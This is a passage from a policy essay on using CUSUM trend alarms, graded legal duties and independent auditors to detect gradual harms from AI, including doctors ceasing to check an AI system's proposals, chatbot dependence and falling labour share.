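A chart can detect a trend and still change nothing if nobody acts on it. The follow-up paper by Dai and colleagues compares two US databases, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database and VAERS. The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond to the customer. Academics had found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from the complaints as a whole. VAERS also consists of individual reports, but officials monitor it for unusual frequencies and investigate any they find.

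Companies can ignore warnings from outsiders even more easily. The non-profit Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Independent monitoring projects can also run out of money, which is a particular problem when changes take years to appear.

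Legislators can fix this by attaching a duty to the alarm. As with the graded thresholds for US nuclear plants, the duty should start with a light requirement, such as a deadline for explaining the rise to the regulator, and become stricter only if the problem persists. Starting lightly also allows a lower alarm level, since a false alarm then takes a few days of staff time rather than forcing a product's withdrawal.

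Running a CUSUM poses little risk to privacy, because it needs only the weekly numbers of reports and sessions, which don't identify anyone. But checking whether the company classified its cases correctly requires someone to read conversations, some of them about illness or abuse. Auditors could do this on the company's premises, using a small sample with names removed. Breaking results down by group is more intrusive, because a company may have to ask users for their age or ethnicity. A regulator could limit these breakdowns to a few large groups, but it would then be slower to notice harm to small ones.

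### Where there is nothing to count

A carefully designed law could deal with growing use, many simultaneous tests and alarms without consequences, as well as most of the privacy problem. Baselines, reporting habits and companies managing their numbers need continuing work by someone independent of the company, so a law with good rules but no funding for auditors would produce poor data.

Several gradual failures have a unit that can be counted, so a trend trigger could work for them. In the hypothetical hospital whose doctors slowly stop checking an AI system's proposals, the unit could be a planted error. If doctors normally miss 20 of 100 planted errors each month, a CUSUM set to detect a rise to 30 would have a reference value of 24.8, almost the same as in the example of minor reports. For people who hand over their judgement to chatbots, a worrying conversation is a usable unit, but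 researchers have to define it before they can count it, and replacing the AI model that classifies the conversations may make new counts incomparable with old ones.

Institutions' declining need for people has no such unit. Officials could count decisions made by AI, but a single hiring decision may involve dozens of steps, some done by people and others by AI, and different ways of dividing it up would give different trends. Labour's share of income avoids this problem, but a country usually gets only four new figures a year, or 40 in a decade. Each figure is closely related to the one before, whereas the basic CUSUM assumes independent observations and a known normal level. Officials could still set a fixed limit for labour's share, as Britain does for inflation. They would have to defend it as a political judgement, because they couldn't reliably tell from the data whether a small fall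 was the start of a lasting decline.

Oversight is somewhere in between, because planted errors can test it only where somebody knows the right answer. In work where AI systems are better than any available checker, such as parts of advanced AI research, nobody may be able to write the planted errors, and the only measure left would be the number of approvals.
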